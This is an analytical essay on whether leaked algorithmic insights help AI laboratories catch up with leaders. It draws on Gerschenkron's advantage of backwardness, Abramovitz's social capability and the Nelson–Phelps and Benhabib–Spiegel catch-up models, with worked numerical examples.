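# Absorptive capacity and the advantage of backwardness in AI catch-up

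## What a leak gives a follower, and what it does not

Absorptive capacity is the ability of a firm, laboratory or country to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. The advantage of backwardness is a latecomer's chance to grow faster by adopting methods others have already developed. Both ideas come from economics. Alexander Gerschenkron wrote about Europe's late industrialisers, and Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal wrote about firms that learn from their rivals' research. The ideas are in tension because a latecomer has the most to copy but may be the least able to copy it.

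In artificial intelligence, the *leader* is the laboratory or country with the most advanced technology, and a *follower* is one trying to catch up. The *frontier* is the best technology in use anywhere at a given time. Leaders try to keep some of what they know secret, but some of those secrets leak.

In the summer of 2024, for instance, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) that OpenAI had a project meant to give its models advanced reasoning abilities. Reuters had seen an internal document and spoken to a person familiar with the matter. According to an extract from the story in Human Progress' *OpenAI Working on New Reasoning Technology*, the document described what Strawberry was supposed to make possible but not how it worked. One source likened it to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method that Stanford researchers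 had developed in 2022. According to The Decoder's summary, an insider called it a special form of post-training, further training that adapts a model to particular tasks after its main training run.

A rival reading this had good reason to think that OpenAI had found something promising, and knew roughly what family of methods it belonged to, but still had nearly all the work to do. It had to judge whether the report was right, since anonymous sources can misunderstand a project and journalists can garble it. It also had to work out the missing details. STaR has a model write out its reasoning on many problems, trains it on the attempts that reach the correct answer, and repeats the cycle. That outline leaves open which problems to use, how many attempts to allow on each, and how to grade an answer when no answer key exists. The rival had to settle such questions by experiment, and then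 check that whatever worked on a small model also worked on a large one. Finally, it had to train the actual model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes three months as a plausible length for such a run, even for a follower that already knows exactly what to do.

Early reports of this kind have continued. In 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* covered an innovative technique behind OpenAI's Astra model while the model was still unreleased.

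### Insights and how they get out

An *algorithmic insight* is knowledge of how to get more capability from the same computing power or data, such as a training method or a design choice. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers both the concept and its practical implementation, but excludes trained models, raw datasets and whatever the whole field already knows. Some insights change the main training run, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning text. Others apply after it, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences among answers to steer a model, or once the model is in use, such as prompting tricks. An insight may fit into a few sentences or be a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code.

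The value of leaked algorithmic improvements is easiest to express in *compute*, the computing power available for experiments and for training and running models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A year of algorithmic progress therefore improved performance about as much as tripling the compute would have.

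A *leak* occurs when an algorithmic insight passes from leader to follower without the leader's sale or consent, or as a by-product of publication or staff moves. The term therefore includes much that isn't theft. Publication lets anyone read about a method, as happened with Google's paper on the transformer, the design from which large language models developed. A researcher who changes employers takes her knowledge and skills with her. Spies obtain code, documents or conversations by hacking, bribing an insider or placing a candidate in a job. Outsiders can also study a released product, including its outputs and response times, to work out how its makers built it.

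AI knowledge now spreads less through publication and more through employees changing jobs. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* describes how Google published the transformer but shared little about how its later Gemini models work, and how OpenAI came to release very little about its most advanced work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes the growing secrecy to commercial interests. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observed that efficiency improvements were already spreading mainly through employees switching companies.

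According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a confidentiality agreement may stop researchers from disclosing a specific fact, but it does not stop them from taking general methods and *tacit knowledge* (know-how gained through practice that documents do not fully convey) elsewhere. Economists call the recruiting firm's gain "learning by hiring". *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence from earlier research that firms gain technological know-how by recruiting engineers from knowledge-rich employers. AI companies evidently think these losses are real. Lawyers told Law360, for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, that companies are turning to trade-secret litigation against competitors and former employees.

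The definition excludes the theft of a finished model. A follower that steals a model's weights, the numbers set in training, can run the model at once without doing any research, but it gets only that one model. An insight is not a usable product, but a capable follower can apply it to every model it trains from then on. The definition also excludes distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, when it transfers only capability. The follower's model improves, but the follower may still not know how the leader built the stronger model.

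### News, idea and recipe

An insight takes up far fewer bytes than a model. *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares stealing a frontier model of about two terabytes with stealing one of the ten most useful kilobytes a laboratory has produced in the past month. Dean calls the second theft about a million times smaller, but on those figures it is closer to two billion times smaller. Dean also estimates that about a thousand employees have fairly broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

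A kilobyte is perhaps 170 words of English. A message that short can be worth stealing only if the recipient supplies nearly everything else. How much the recipient must supply depends on whether the message contains the news that something is possible, the idea behind it, or a working recipe.

Just knowing that something is possible can help a follower a great deal. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, writing in the early Cold War, argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer", though the figure is rhetorical. He thought the one secret of the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that it could be built, and that the US gave this away by using it. But he also assumed that followers had the capacity to use this knowledge. He expected other countries to build the bomb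 within a few years because so many places already had able scientists and laboratory facilities. Epoch AI describes the same mechanism in AI as a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others to put a lot of effort into reproducing it. The name refers to the running time that other athletes soon matched after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

A follower learns where to look from a leaked idea, which can be very compact. Participants in the RAND workshop thought the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also consider an adversary who had obtained the core techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback before they were published. That adversary would have had no model to deploy, but could have used the techniques to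 greatly improve any large language model it was able to train.

A working recipe adds the code, the settings, the mixture of data, the order of the steps, and ideally a record of what failed. It is bulkier and harder to steal, and part of it may exist only as tacit knowledge. The Strawberry story was mostly news, with a hint of the idea and no recipe.

A made-up example shows how news of a rival's success, the idea behind it and the recipe for it differ. A laboratory thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a workable method exists for some problem. Looking for it would cost $50 million, and finding it would be worth $200 million after paying for the final training run. The expected return is only $40 million, so the laboratory does not look. News of a rival's success raises the odds to near certainty, and the expected net gain from the same search is now about $150 million. The idea lowers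 the cost of the search, say to $15 million, because the laboratory can skip most of the wrong directions. The recipe lowers it further, say to $5 million. In every case the laboratory must still pay for the final training run. The two lower figures also assume it has researchers who can turn an idea or a file of code into a working system. Without them, the cost might be far higher, or no amount of money might be enough.

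### The argument under test

That last assumption is the start of an argument that leaks matter less than they seem to, or matter only in certain hands. Set out in full, it runs:

1. An insight is worth nothing to a follower until the follower has recognised, assimilated and applied it.
2. Doing so takes researchers who already work on such problems.
3. It also takes compute.
4. Nothing else can stand in for these.

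Therefore leaks help only followers that are already strong.

Premise 1 has an exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an actor unable to use a stolen insight might still sell it or pass it on to someone better equipped. The premise therefore holds for the value of using an insight, but not for the value of trading it.

Wiener had an example for premise 2 from his own war work. An integral equation he had helped to solve came up in three separate military projects. Secrecy kept the teams from talking, so they in effect discovered the result three times independently, losing six months to a year and probably more. He added in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that an enemy could not have evaluated or used the results without access to the informal talk that went on despite the rules. The example only partly supports the premise, because it shows scientists on the same side who had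 the talent to use each other's work but failed to benefit from it.

Premise 3 draws on Cottier's *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), which lists four key inputs to AI development: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent. A leak supplies only the algorithmic insights. The numbered argument leaves out data, although the RAND study lists it with compute and engineering talent as something a thief of recipes must have. The amount of compute an insight requires surely varies. A better prompt takes almost none to try, while a new architecture for the main training run takes much more. The RAND study warns that low-compute techniques such as better prompting could let small teams, even individuals, get more out of publicly available models.

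Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest challenge to premise 3. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. At the historical rate of a threefold gain a year, a tenfold advantage in compute equals about two years of algorithmic progress, and a hundredfold advantage equals about four. His prediction therefore holds only if a leak covers several years of work or a breakthrough is far bigger than average.

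The conclusion depends mostly on premise 4. Premises 1 to 3 establish only that somebody has to do the work and that the work needs machines. If a follower can hire the people after the leak, rent the machines, or give the work to AI systems, it need not have been strong beforehand, and the conclusion fails even though premises 1 to 3 are true.

If a "strong" follower is defined as one that can use leaks, the conclusion is true by definition. Strength has to mean something observable in advance, such as the number of experienced researchers a follower employs and the compute it controls. Even by that definition, a strong follower may need a leak less, although it can do more with one. A leak saves a follower, at most, the time it would have needed to find the insight by itself, and a strong follower would have found it sooner.

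"Help only followers that are already strong" can also mean three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

On the *no-gain* reading, a weak follower gains nothing from a leak. One clear case of a small, poorly equipped group using a leaked insight would refute this.

The *smaller-gain* reading is that weak followers benefit, but less than strong ones. One success story can't settle this, because testing it requires comparing followers of different strength that had access to the same knowledge, and accounting for what each would have discovered on its own.

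On the *still-behind* reading, a weak follower gains from leaks, perhaps a good deal, but still loses ground. Suppose the frontier advances by twelve months' worth of progress each year. A weak follower makes eight months' worth through its own efforts and gains two more from leaks, so it ends the year two months further behind instead of four. A stronger follower that makes nine months' worth itself and gains five from leaks closes the gap by two months. The *catch-up threshold* is the level of capacity, somewhere between these two, below which a follower keeps falling further behind despite gaining from leaks.

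Epoch AI comes closest to this last reading. The leader keeps advancing while the follower runs experiments and trains its model, and the leader can also copy the follower. If both benefit equally from the same trick, a tenfold gap in compute remains a tenfold gap. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a gap that large, though it describes its evidence as limited and does not rule out the possibility. Testing the still-behind reading requires tracking the gap over several years, because a follower can reproduce one method while the gap widens.

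## Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness

The idea that a latecomer can benefit from being behind comes mainly from the Harvard economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. He wrote an essay on it for a 1951 conference in Chicago, published it in 1952, and made it the opening chapter of a book with the same title in 1962.

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), Gerschenkron argued that a backward country might develop quite differently from an advanced one precisely because it was backward. Germany could copy England, which had had nobody to copy. He complained that most thinking about backward countries followed Karl Marx, who had written that an industrial country offers a less developed one "a picture of the latter's future". Gerschenkron accepted that Germany had followed England's path in the second half of the nineteenth century, but he called Marx's claim a half-truth.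 Marx himself, in letters of 1877 and 1881, refused to turn his account of Western Europe into a law for all nations. Gerschenkron's argument also conflicted with Walt Rostow's *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), which had every country pass through the same sequence of stages.

Backwardness is an advantage because a country that starts late can adopt in a few years what took the leaders generations to develop. The further behind it is, the more there is to adopt. Lin (2016), in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*, also credits Gerschenkron with the point that a latecomer has fewer users of old machinery who will resist the new. Gerschenkron thought latecomers did best by going straight to the most modern equipment. German blast furnaces overtook English ones, and by the early twentieth century those of southern Russia, a still more backward region, were overtaking the German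 ones. He argued that labour-saving machines were worth having even in poor countries with cheap labour, because workers used to factory discipline were scarce in a peasant society.

He also expected growth to begin suddenly. A railway needs steel, coal and engineering works, and those industries need one another as customers, so developing many industries at once may succeed where developing one alone would fail. Political pressure also builds up. *Alexander Gerschenkron* (Fishlow, 2003) explains that backwardness creates a tension between what other countries have shown to be possible and the stagnation at home, which drives institutional change.

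Gerschenkron closed the book with six propositions, which Lin reproduces. The more backward a country's economy was:

1. the more likely its industrialisation was to start with a sudden spurt of fast manufacturing growth;
2. the more it favoured large plants and large firms;
3. the more it concentrated on producer goods, such as steel and machinery, over consumer goods;
4. the harder it squeezed household consumption;
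5. the more it relied on special institutions to supply capital and direction, by compulsion if necessary;
6. the less its farmers could offer industry a growing market.

Thorstein Veblen had made a related argument in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915). He thought Germany had taken over England's machine technology without the old habits and equipment that had grown up around it in England. British railways, for example, ran small freight wagons and had built their sidings and terminals to fit them, so nobody could easily switch to larger ones. Abramovitz, in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), argued more generally that a country's capital is a web of interlocking parts, and that replacing one part is hard when the others belong to different owners. He thought it was still unsettled how much of Britain's slowdown this explained.

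Abramovitz also gives the clearest account of why those further behind have more to gain. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the best available machines improve by 2 per cent a year. A leader replaces a ten-year-old machine that was up to date when it arrived, and the new one is about 22 per cent better. A follower replaces a machine of the same age whose design was already twenty years old when it arrived, so the new one makes up thirty years of progress and is about 81 per cent better. Ten years later the follower is replacing an up-to-date machine too and gains only 22 per cent, so this kind of catch-up slows as the follower closes the gap.

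### Substitutes for what was missing

Gerschenkron's other main idea is that a latecomer can find substitutes for the supposed prerequisites of industry that it lacks. England had private capital, experienced entrepreneurs and skilled workers, but he observed that several countries had industrialised without some of these because something else served the same purpose.

Early English manufacturers could often finance a mill from their own savings and profits. By the time Germany industrialised, a competitive ironworks cost far more, and few German businessmen had enough money to build one. Large banks supplied the capital through long-term loans. They also helped run the firms they financed, which partly made up for a lack of business experience. German industrial output grew by about 4.5 per cent a year between 1882 and 1896, its fastest rate of the century up to then. This is consistent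 with Gerschenkron's account, but the growth rate alone doesn't show how much of the growth the banks caused.

Russia was further behind than Germany. Capital was so scarce, and trust in business so low, that banks could not have raised enough to finance industry, so in Gerschenkron's account the state financed it instead. The state's main effort came in the 1890s, under finance minister Sergei Witte. The government built railways, which created demand for heavy industry's products, and made the peasantry bear much of the cost. Gerschenkron regarded the state's role as temporary. He argued that between the revolution of 1905 and the First World War, Russian banks took over the leading role that German banks had played earlier, while German industry was outgrowing its dependence on banks.

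These cases show that what the leader had is a poor guide to what a follower needs, which bears on the premise that nothing can substitute for a follower's own researchers and compute. According to Fishlow, state intervention made up for shortages of skilled labour and technological capacity as well as capital. If so, an AI laboratory that lacks something that helped the leader succeed may also find another way to get the same result.

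But a follower that lacks a prerequisite may well lack the substitute for it too. Russia needed a government that could raise large sums and manage a railway programme. In Bulgaria, one of Gerschenkron's own cases, the state tried to promote industry, but the country never had a great spurt.

### Social capability

Gerschenkron linked greater backwardness to greater opportunity only for countries that had enough usable resources and no great obstacle to industry, such as the serfdom that Russia kept until 1861. *How far can Gerschenkron's theory of Economic Backwardness be applied …* (Gardiner, 2022) reports that, five years after the book appeared, he warned the Economic History Association that his scheme would not work as well worldwide, because societies, politics, resources and the available technology differed too much.

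Abramovitz, an economist at Stanford, made this caution a condition for catching up. He pointed out that backwardness is seldom an accident, and that whatever kept a country from reaching high productivity in the past will probably also hinder it from adopting other people's methods. He called the quality it needs *social capability*, a term he took from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky's work on Japan. It includes technical competence (roughly measured by years of schooling), experience in running large firms and raising capital for them, and openness to new firms and products. A country's prospects are best, in his phrase, when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced".

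Even a capable country may be slow to realise its potential. The pace depends on how well knowledge spreads, how easily workers can change occupations and regions, and how much firms invest.

Abramovitz admitted of social capability that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it". If we infer a country's capability from the fact that it caught up, we can't then use capability to explain the catch-up. Calling an AI follower "strong" because it managed to use a leak is circular in the same way. Capability can also change during catch-up. Countries that adopt a new technology find out which of their schools, firms and laws don't suit it, and improve them with experience. Similarly, an AI follower that is too weak to use one leak might become able to use later ones by struggling with it.

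Abramovitz tested whether laggards grow faster, using Angus Maddison's estimates of output per hour worked in 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. The correlation between the countries' rankings by productivity in 1870 and by subsequent growth was −0.97, where −1 would mean that they grew in exact reverse order of their initial productivity, with the least productive growing fastest. Among the 15 countries other than the United States, the standard deviation of productivity also fell from half of the group's average to 15 per cent of it.

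The tendency to catch up varied widely over time, though. The correlation between countries' initial productivity and their later growth was only −0.32 for 1870 to 1890. It turned positive between 1938 and 1950, when the average productivity gap behind the United States grew by 39 per cent as the Second World War hit the poorer countries hardest. It was −0.92 from 1950 to 1979. Abramovitz attributes the post-war surge to a rare combination of large gaps, better-educated populations with more experience of big business, and open trade with heavy investment.

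These numbers support the idea of a potential for catch-up, but they overstate its strength. Abramovitz acknowledges that every country in the sample had made the transition to modern growth, so the sample leaves out countries that failed to do so. Errors in the 1870 estimates would also push the correlation in the direction he found, because a country whose starting level Maddison had put too low would appear to have grown faster than it did.

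The followers also converged with one another much more than they caught up with the leader. On average they made no net gain on the United States in more than a century. One reason Abramovitz gives is that the best methods of the time, such as mass production, were profitable only with a large market, and often required a lot of capital and raw materials, all of which the United States had. A European manufacturer could understand an American assembly line and still be unable to sell enough to justify one. If an AI technique works only at very large scale, a follower short of compute is in a similar position.

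### How the thesis has fared

Lin looked beyond the countries that succeeded and found a much less encouraging record. He lists 28 economies whose GDP per head rose by more than ten percentage points relative to the American level between 1950 and 2008. South Korea climbed from 9 to 63 per cent of that level and Taiwan from 10 to 67 per cent. Over the same years Argentina fell from 52 to 35 per cent and Venezuela from 78 to 34 per cent. More than four-fifths of the world's countries persistently had half the American level or less. In practice, Lin writes, there seems to be a disadvantage of backwardness. GDP per head is an imperfect guide to technology, since discovering oil can raise it (Equatorial Guinea is third on his list). Still, this record makes it hard to conclude that a backlog of known methods is usually enough for a country to catch up.

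The postwar record is also a problem for Gerschenkron's theory of substitutes. After 1945 many poor countries used the state to raise capital for large-scale heavy industry, much as his most backward European countries had done. Lin reports that they typically grew fast for a while and then suffered long stagnation and frequent crises. Gerschenkron had worked mostly from countries where the substitutes succeeded, which is a poor basis for judging how often they do. Fishlow, a former student of his, makes a similar criticism. Gerschenkron did treat Austria as a failure, but failures had no central place in his theory.

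Fishlow's other main complaint is that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the groups competing to control the state. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, use a formal model to show why that matters. A ruling elite may block new technology that could weaken its hold on power. Elites are unlikely to do this when they face strong political competition or are too entrenched to fear replacement. They are most likely to do it when competition is limited but they still feel threatened. The government of such a country might have good reason not to adopt new technology, even with an enormous backlog to draw on.

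Gerschenkron's thesis is hard to test. According to the lecture notes *Gerschenkron's Theory of Economics Backwardness*, he never clearly defined backwardness. Economists who tried to test his propositions lacked adequate data on plant size and consumption, and it isn't clear that France, one of his cases, ever had a spurt of the kind he described. Fishlow nonetheless praises him for building an explicit and testable model. That seems a little generous when backwardness has no agreed measure, but the model does make conditional predictions, which a fixed sequence of stages cannot. Fishlow also warns that an advantage in one historical setting can easily become a disadvantage in another.

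### What an AI follower saves

AI is a very different setting. A follower can save money in several ways, some of which depend much more on a leak than others do.

The leader has to run the experiments that fail as well as the one that works. A follower that knows which approach succeeded can skip most of the failures. When the leader does not publish its methods, this advantage depends heavily on leaks. It is larger if the leaks also cover the failed experiments, because many failed approaches are similar to the successful one.

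*Certainty that the goal is reachable* usually requires no leak, because everyone can see that a product is possible once the leader releases it. In the invented example of the $50 million search, that certainty alone made the search worth paying for. A leak provides it earlier, giving followers a head start equal to the time between the rumour and the release.

*Cheaper and better hardware and tools* are available to any follower that waits and has the money to buy them. Without stealing anything, it can train on newer chips with better software and methods that have since become common knowledge. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, the rate in the RAND study, a follower that trains sixteen months after the leader needs a quarter as much. But the leader can also buy the new chips and use the new methods, so waiting makes it cheaper to reach the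 leader's earlier level but does not by itself close the gap.

A German mill owner who bought an English steam engine did not have to invent it, but he still had to pay for the engine, the coal and the men who kept it running. An AI follower has similar bills:

- checking that the leaked information is correct and complete;
- employing people who can turn it into working code;
- running experiments to fit the method to its own models and machines;
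- obtaining suitable data;
- paying for the final training run;
- providing the compute to run the finished model for its users.

An insight may reduce some of these costs. For instance, a more efficient training method makes the final run cheaper. The follower still has to pay the rest, much of it before having anything to sell.

### Where the comparison with industry breaks down

Abramovitz wrote that the potential for fast growth took effect "later if not sooner". Some of the countries he studied needed most of a century to overcome what held them back, and there was still plenty left worth adopting. An AI follower has much less time. If it takes two years to put an insight to use, the compute needed for a given level of performance will have halved three times by then, at the same historical rate, and the leader may well have replaced the method. A fast-moving frontier adds to the backlog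 of methods a follower can adopt, so the possible gain is larger, but the follower must also absorb new methods faster to avoid losing ground. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps expressed this relationship in an equation in 1966.

Veblen's advantage of a fresh start is probably smaller in AI too. British railways were stuck with their wagons and sidings for decades. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a leader with enough money is rarely tied to old equipment for long.

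Nineteenth-century followers could also buy much of the frontier technology. British engineering firms were in the business of selling machines, and they exported locomotives and textile machinery. Britain had tried to prevent this by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843. Once a machine arrived, local mechanics could take it apart and learn from it. Some AI developers let anyone download their models, but many sell only access to a model that stays on computers they control. A developer can also reserve its best model for its own researchers and keep its existence secret. Rivals then can't buy the model, and they may learn that such a model is possible only if the information leaks.

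## Nelson and Phelps: education sets the speed of catch-up

Gerschenkron gave reasons why a latecomer might grow quickly, but no formula for how quickly. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), by the economists Richard Nelson of RAND and Edmund Phelps of Yale, proposed a formula in which the speed of catch-up depends on education.

Growth theory at the time treated education as an input to production, like machinery. In this view, an educated worker produced more than an uneducated one even if technology never changed. Nelson and Phelps thought this described routine work, such as running a power saw, well enough. They expected education to matter most in work that requires people to keep up with and understand new methods.

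Their main example was American farming. The Department of Agriculture, farm journals, the radio and seed companies spread information about new products and processes, which any farmer could receive. Farmers with more education tended to adopt the productive innovations earlier. Nelson and Phelps argued that these farmers took less risk in trying something new because they understood the information better and were less likely to mistake a poor idea for a promising one. A farmer who understood little of the journals was prudent to wait until his better-educated friends had succeeded with a technique.

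Nelson and Phelps conceded that family background may explain part of the pattern, since some farmers were both progressive and educated because they came from prosperous, progressive families. But they replied that educated farmers certainly did read more of the technical literature, presumably because doing so was profitable.

All the farmers in this example have access to the same information, as followers would if a leak reached them all at once, and they differ only in their ability to use it. The less educated farmer also adopts the technique, but later, after his neighbours have tested it.

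### From a fixed lag to a share of the gap

Nelson and Phelps turned the idea into two small models. In both, the frontier T is the level of technology that would prevail if every new technique spread instantly. It grows at a constant rate λ, so T(t) = T₀e^(λt). A is the level of technology in use, and h is the average education of the people in a position to innovate.

In the simpler model, the technology in use today is the frontier of some years ago:

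A(t) = T(t − w(h))

The lag, w, gets shorter as h rises. Because A follows the frontier's path with a fixed delay, it grows at the same rate λ, and education affects only how far behind it is. Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with this model because they thought the lag should also depend on how profitable the techniques not yet adopted are, and that more education was unlikely to shorten it immediately.

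In their other model, the follower works through a share of the gap each year:

dA/dt = φ(h)(T − A)

The left side is the speed at which the technology in use improves. T − A is the backlog of techniques the follower could still adopt. The catch-up rate, φ, is how fast the follower works through that backlog, and it rises with education. With no education, φ is zero and the follower adopts nothing, however large the backlog.

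To see where this leads, let x = A/T be the follower's position relative to the frontier. Adoption raises x, while the frontier's own growth lowers it:

dx/dt = φ(1 − x) − λx

A follower that is far behind has a great deal to copy, so it gains ground. One that is very close has little left to copy, so it loses ground. The two effects balance at

x = A/T = φ/(φ + λ)

and the follower approaches this level from either side. Once it arrives, x stays constant, which means that A grows at λ, exactly as fast as the frontier. A higher φ speeds up growth for a while and raises the follower's level for good, but it leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. Capacity sets the size of the gap.

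Suppose the frontier trebles every year, so that λ = 1.1, which is close to the historical pace of algorithmic progress in language models. A quick laboratory with φ = 2.2 would halve its gap about every four months if the frontier stood still. With the frontier moving, it settles at 2.2/3.3, or two thirds of the frontier, which puts it about 4.4 months behind. A slow laboratory with φ = 0.55 would need fifteen months to halve the same gap if the frontier stood still. With the frontier moving, it settles at 0.55/1.65, or one third of the frontier, which puts it a year behind. Both then improve threefold every year. If A measures how much capability a laboratory gets from its compute, the quick one needs 1.5 times as much compute as the leader for the same result, and the slow one needs three times as much.

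Nelson and Phelps assumed that T is knowledge already open to anyone. When a leader hides its methods, φ must also depend on how much leaks out, and a steady flow of leaks raises it. If leaks double φ for both laboratories, the slow one rises from a third of the frontier to a half, and its lag falls from 12 months to 7.6. The quick one rises from two thirds to four fifths, and its lag falls from 4.4 months to 2.4. The slow laboratory saves more time, whereas the argument about strong followers holds only if the quick one does.

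A single leak, by contrast, raises A once but does not change φ. If a leak lifted the slow laboratory from a third of the frontier to two thirds, the laboratory would be back at about 40 per cent a year later, because the frontier would have moved on and the laboratory would absorb new advances no faster than before.

Nelson and Phelps called these "only partial models and excessively simple ones". The models take the frontier's advance and each country's level of education as given, and they assume that followers do no research of their own. For AI, the last assumption matters most, because every serious follower is trying to invent as well as copy.

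### Adding the follower's own research

The economists Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel filled this gap. Benhabib and Spiegel (1994), in *The role of human capital in economic development*, replaced the abstract frontier with the technology of the leading country, A_m, and let each country i also innovate at a rate g_i:

growth of A_i = g_i + c_i(A_m/A_i − 1)

Here c_i is the catch-up rate, the counterpart of φ. Both g_i and c_i rise with education, or at least never fall. The leader has nobody to copy, so it grows at its own rate of innovation, g_m. To find a follower's long-run position, set its growth equal to g_m and solve for the ratio:

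A_i/A_m = c_i/(c_i + g_m − g_i)

With g_i = 0 this is the Nelson–Phelps result again. Every follower still ends up growing as fast as the leader, which Benhabib and Spiegel compare to a locomotive pulling the others along, though they add that reaching that point may take extremely long. A country with more education than the leader would eventually overtake it, because it would innovate faster and could also copy the leader until it caught up.

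They then looked at 78 countries between 1965 and 1985 and found no significant relationship between growth in schooling and growth in income. The estimate was usually negative. If education is an ordinary ingredient of production, countries that added more of it should have grown faster. Part of the reason for the result could be that many African countries started with so little schooling that a small improvement was a large percentage increase, but the result held when they excluded Africa.

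The *level* of schooling predicted growth better. Once Benhabib and Spiegel allowed for how poor each country was at the start, countries with more schooling grew faster, as we'd expect if education works by helping a country adopt and develop technology.

For a more direct test, they multiplied each country's schooling by its distance behind the richest country. This term, which measures catch-up, was significant in the full sample. When they split the countries into thirds by income, it was significant only in the poorest third, where countries with more schooling gained more from being behind. In the richest third, schooling seemed to help through a country's own innovation instead, though the estimate narrowly missed significance at the 5 per cent level. In the middle third, neither effect appeared. Each group had only 26 countries, so the split is suggestive at most, but it fits the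 view that capacity matters a great deal to the countries furthest behind.

### How a follower can fall behind for good

In both models so far, any follower with some capacity eventually keeps pace. That is hard to square with countries that fell further and further behind over the twentieth century. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, showed that a small change to the equation is enough to produce such countries:

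growth of A_i = g_i + c_i(1 − A_i/A_m)

They call this the *logistic* form and the earlier one the *exponential* form. The two are nearly the same for a follower close to the leader, but they diverge as the gap widens. At half the leader's level, copying adds c to the follower's growth rate under the exponential form and 0.5c under the logistic form. At a tenth of the leader's level, it adds 9c and 0.9c, and at a hundredth, 99c and 0.99c.

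Under the exponential form, then, a follower that keeps slipping eventually gets a push large enough to stop it. Under the logistic form, the push can never exceed c. The fastest the follower can ever grow is g_i + c_i, and if that is less than g_m it loses ground for ever. This is the catch-up threshold. A follower that clears it settles at

A_i/A_m = (c_i + g_i − g_m)/c_i

and the ratio for any other follower goes to zero. That includes a follower for which c_i + g_i exactly equals g_m. The 2002 draft has this borderline follower holding its starting position, which is a slip. Its growth rate is below the leader's whenever it has any technology at all, so it drifts towards zero too, only very slowly.

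Benhabib and Spiegel borrow one explanation for the ceiling on the benefit of backwardness from Susanto Basu and David Weil, who argued in 1998 that frontier technology may not suit a country whose mix of capital and labour is very different from the leader's. A method designed for workers with a lot of machinery is of little immediate use to workers with hardly any. Another explanation, from epidemiology, is that new methods may spread through contact between people who use them and people who don't, so where few people use anything modern, there are few to learn from.

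Benhabib and Spiegel also trace the difference to the cost of imitation, which may be the most useful way to think about AI. Suppose copying gets cheaper the further behind a follower is, because it can pick the easiest items from a huge backlog. If the cost can fall to zero, every follower eventually keeps pace with the leader. If it falls only to some minimum, a follower that cannot afford the minimum often enough keeps falling further behind. An AI follower does face something like a minimum, since it needs people able to make sense of the code at all. But the compute needed to match an old model keeps falling, which makes the older items in the backlog cheaper to copy. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

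Economists call the result *convergence clubs*, groups of countries that grow alongside one another while the gaps between the groups widen. Peter Howitt and David Mayer-Foulkes built a model of this kind in 2002. Its top group does research at the frontier, its middle group uses other countries' technology and keeps pace from a lower level, and its bottom group stagnates. Basu and Weil, as Benhabib and Spiegel summarise them, thought a country could leave a lower club by investing.

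### A strong and a weak follower

We can now add leaks to the logistic model. Suppose the leader grows at g_m = 1.1, again roughly tripling each year. A strong follower innovates at g = 0.5 and has a catch-up rate of c = 0.9, while a weak follower has g = 0.1 and c = 0.4. These numbers are invented, and both followers start at a third of the frontier.

A steady flow of leaks doubles each follower's c. Treating leaks as a multiplier has some support in Benhabib and Spiegel, who suggest that a country's catch-up rate could be its human capital multiplied by a factor for the barriers it faces. Secrecy is one such barrier, and leaks reduce it, so the same people can absorb more.

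| Level relative to the frontier | Start | After 1 year | After 3 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong follower, no leaks (c = 0.9) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Strong follower, leaks (c = 1.8) | 33% | 51% | 65% | 67% |
| Weak follower, no leaks (c = 0.4) | 33% | 17% | 5% | falls to 0 |
| Weak follower, leaks (c = 0.8) | 33% | 22% | 11% | falls to 0 |

The strong follower is above the threshold with or without leaks, because 0.9 + 0.5 is more than 1.1. Leaks raise it from a third of the frontier, (0.9 + 0.5 − 1.1)/0.9, to two thirds, (1.8 + 0.5 − 1.1)/1.8. The weak follower can grow at most at 0.5 without leaks and 0.9 with them. Both rates are below 1.1, so it falls behind without limit.

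Leaks help the weak follower too. After three years, it is about two and a half times as advanced as it would have been without them, while the strong follower is about twice as advanced. In percentage points of the frontier, however, the strong follower gains 32 and the weak one 7. The logistic model therefore contradicts the no-gain reading of the argument and supports the still-behind reading. Whether it supports the smaller-gain reading depends on the measure and the time elapsed. After one year, the strong follower has gained more on both measures.

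Whether the weak follower can keep pace also depends on how much leaks. Its catch-up rate would have to exceed 1.0, two and a half times its original value. If leaks tripled the rate to 1.2, the follower would settle at a sixth of the frontier level. Even under the logistic form, the capacity threshold depends on the amount of leakage.

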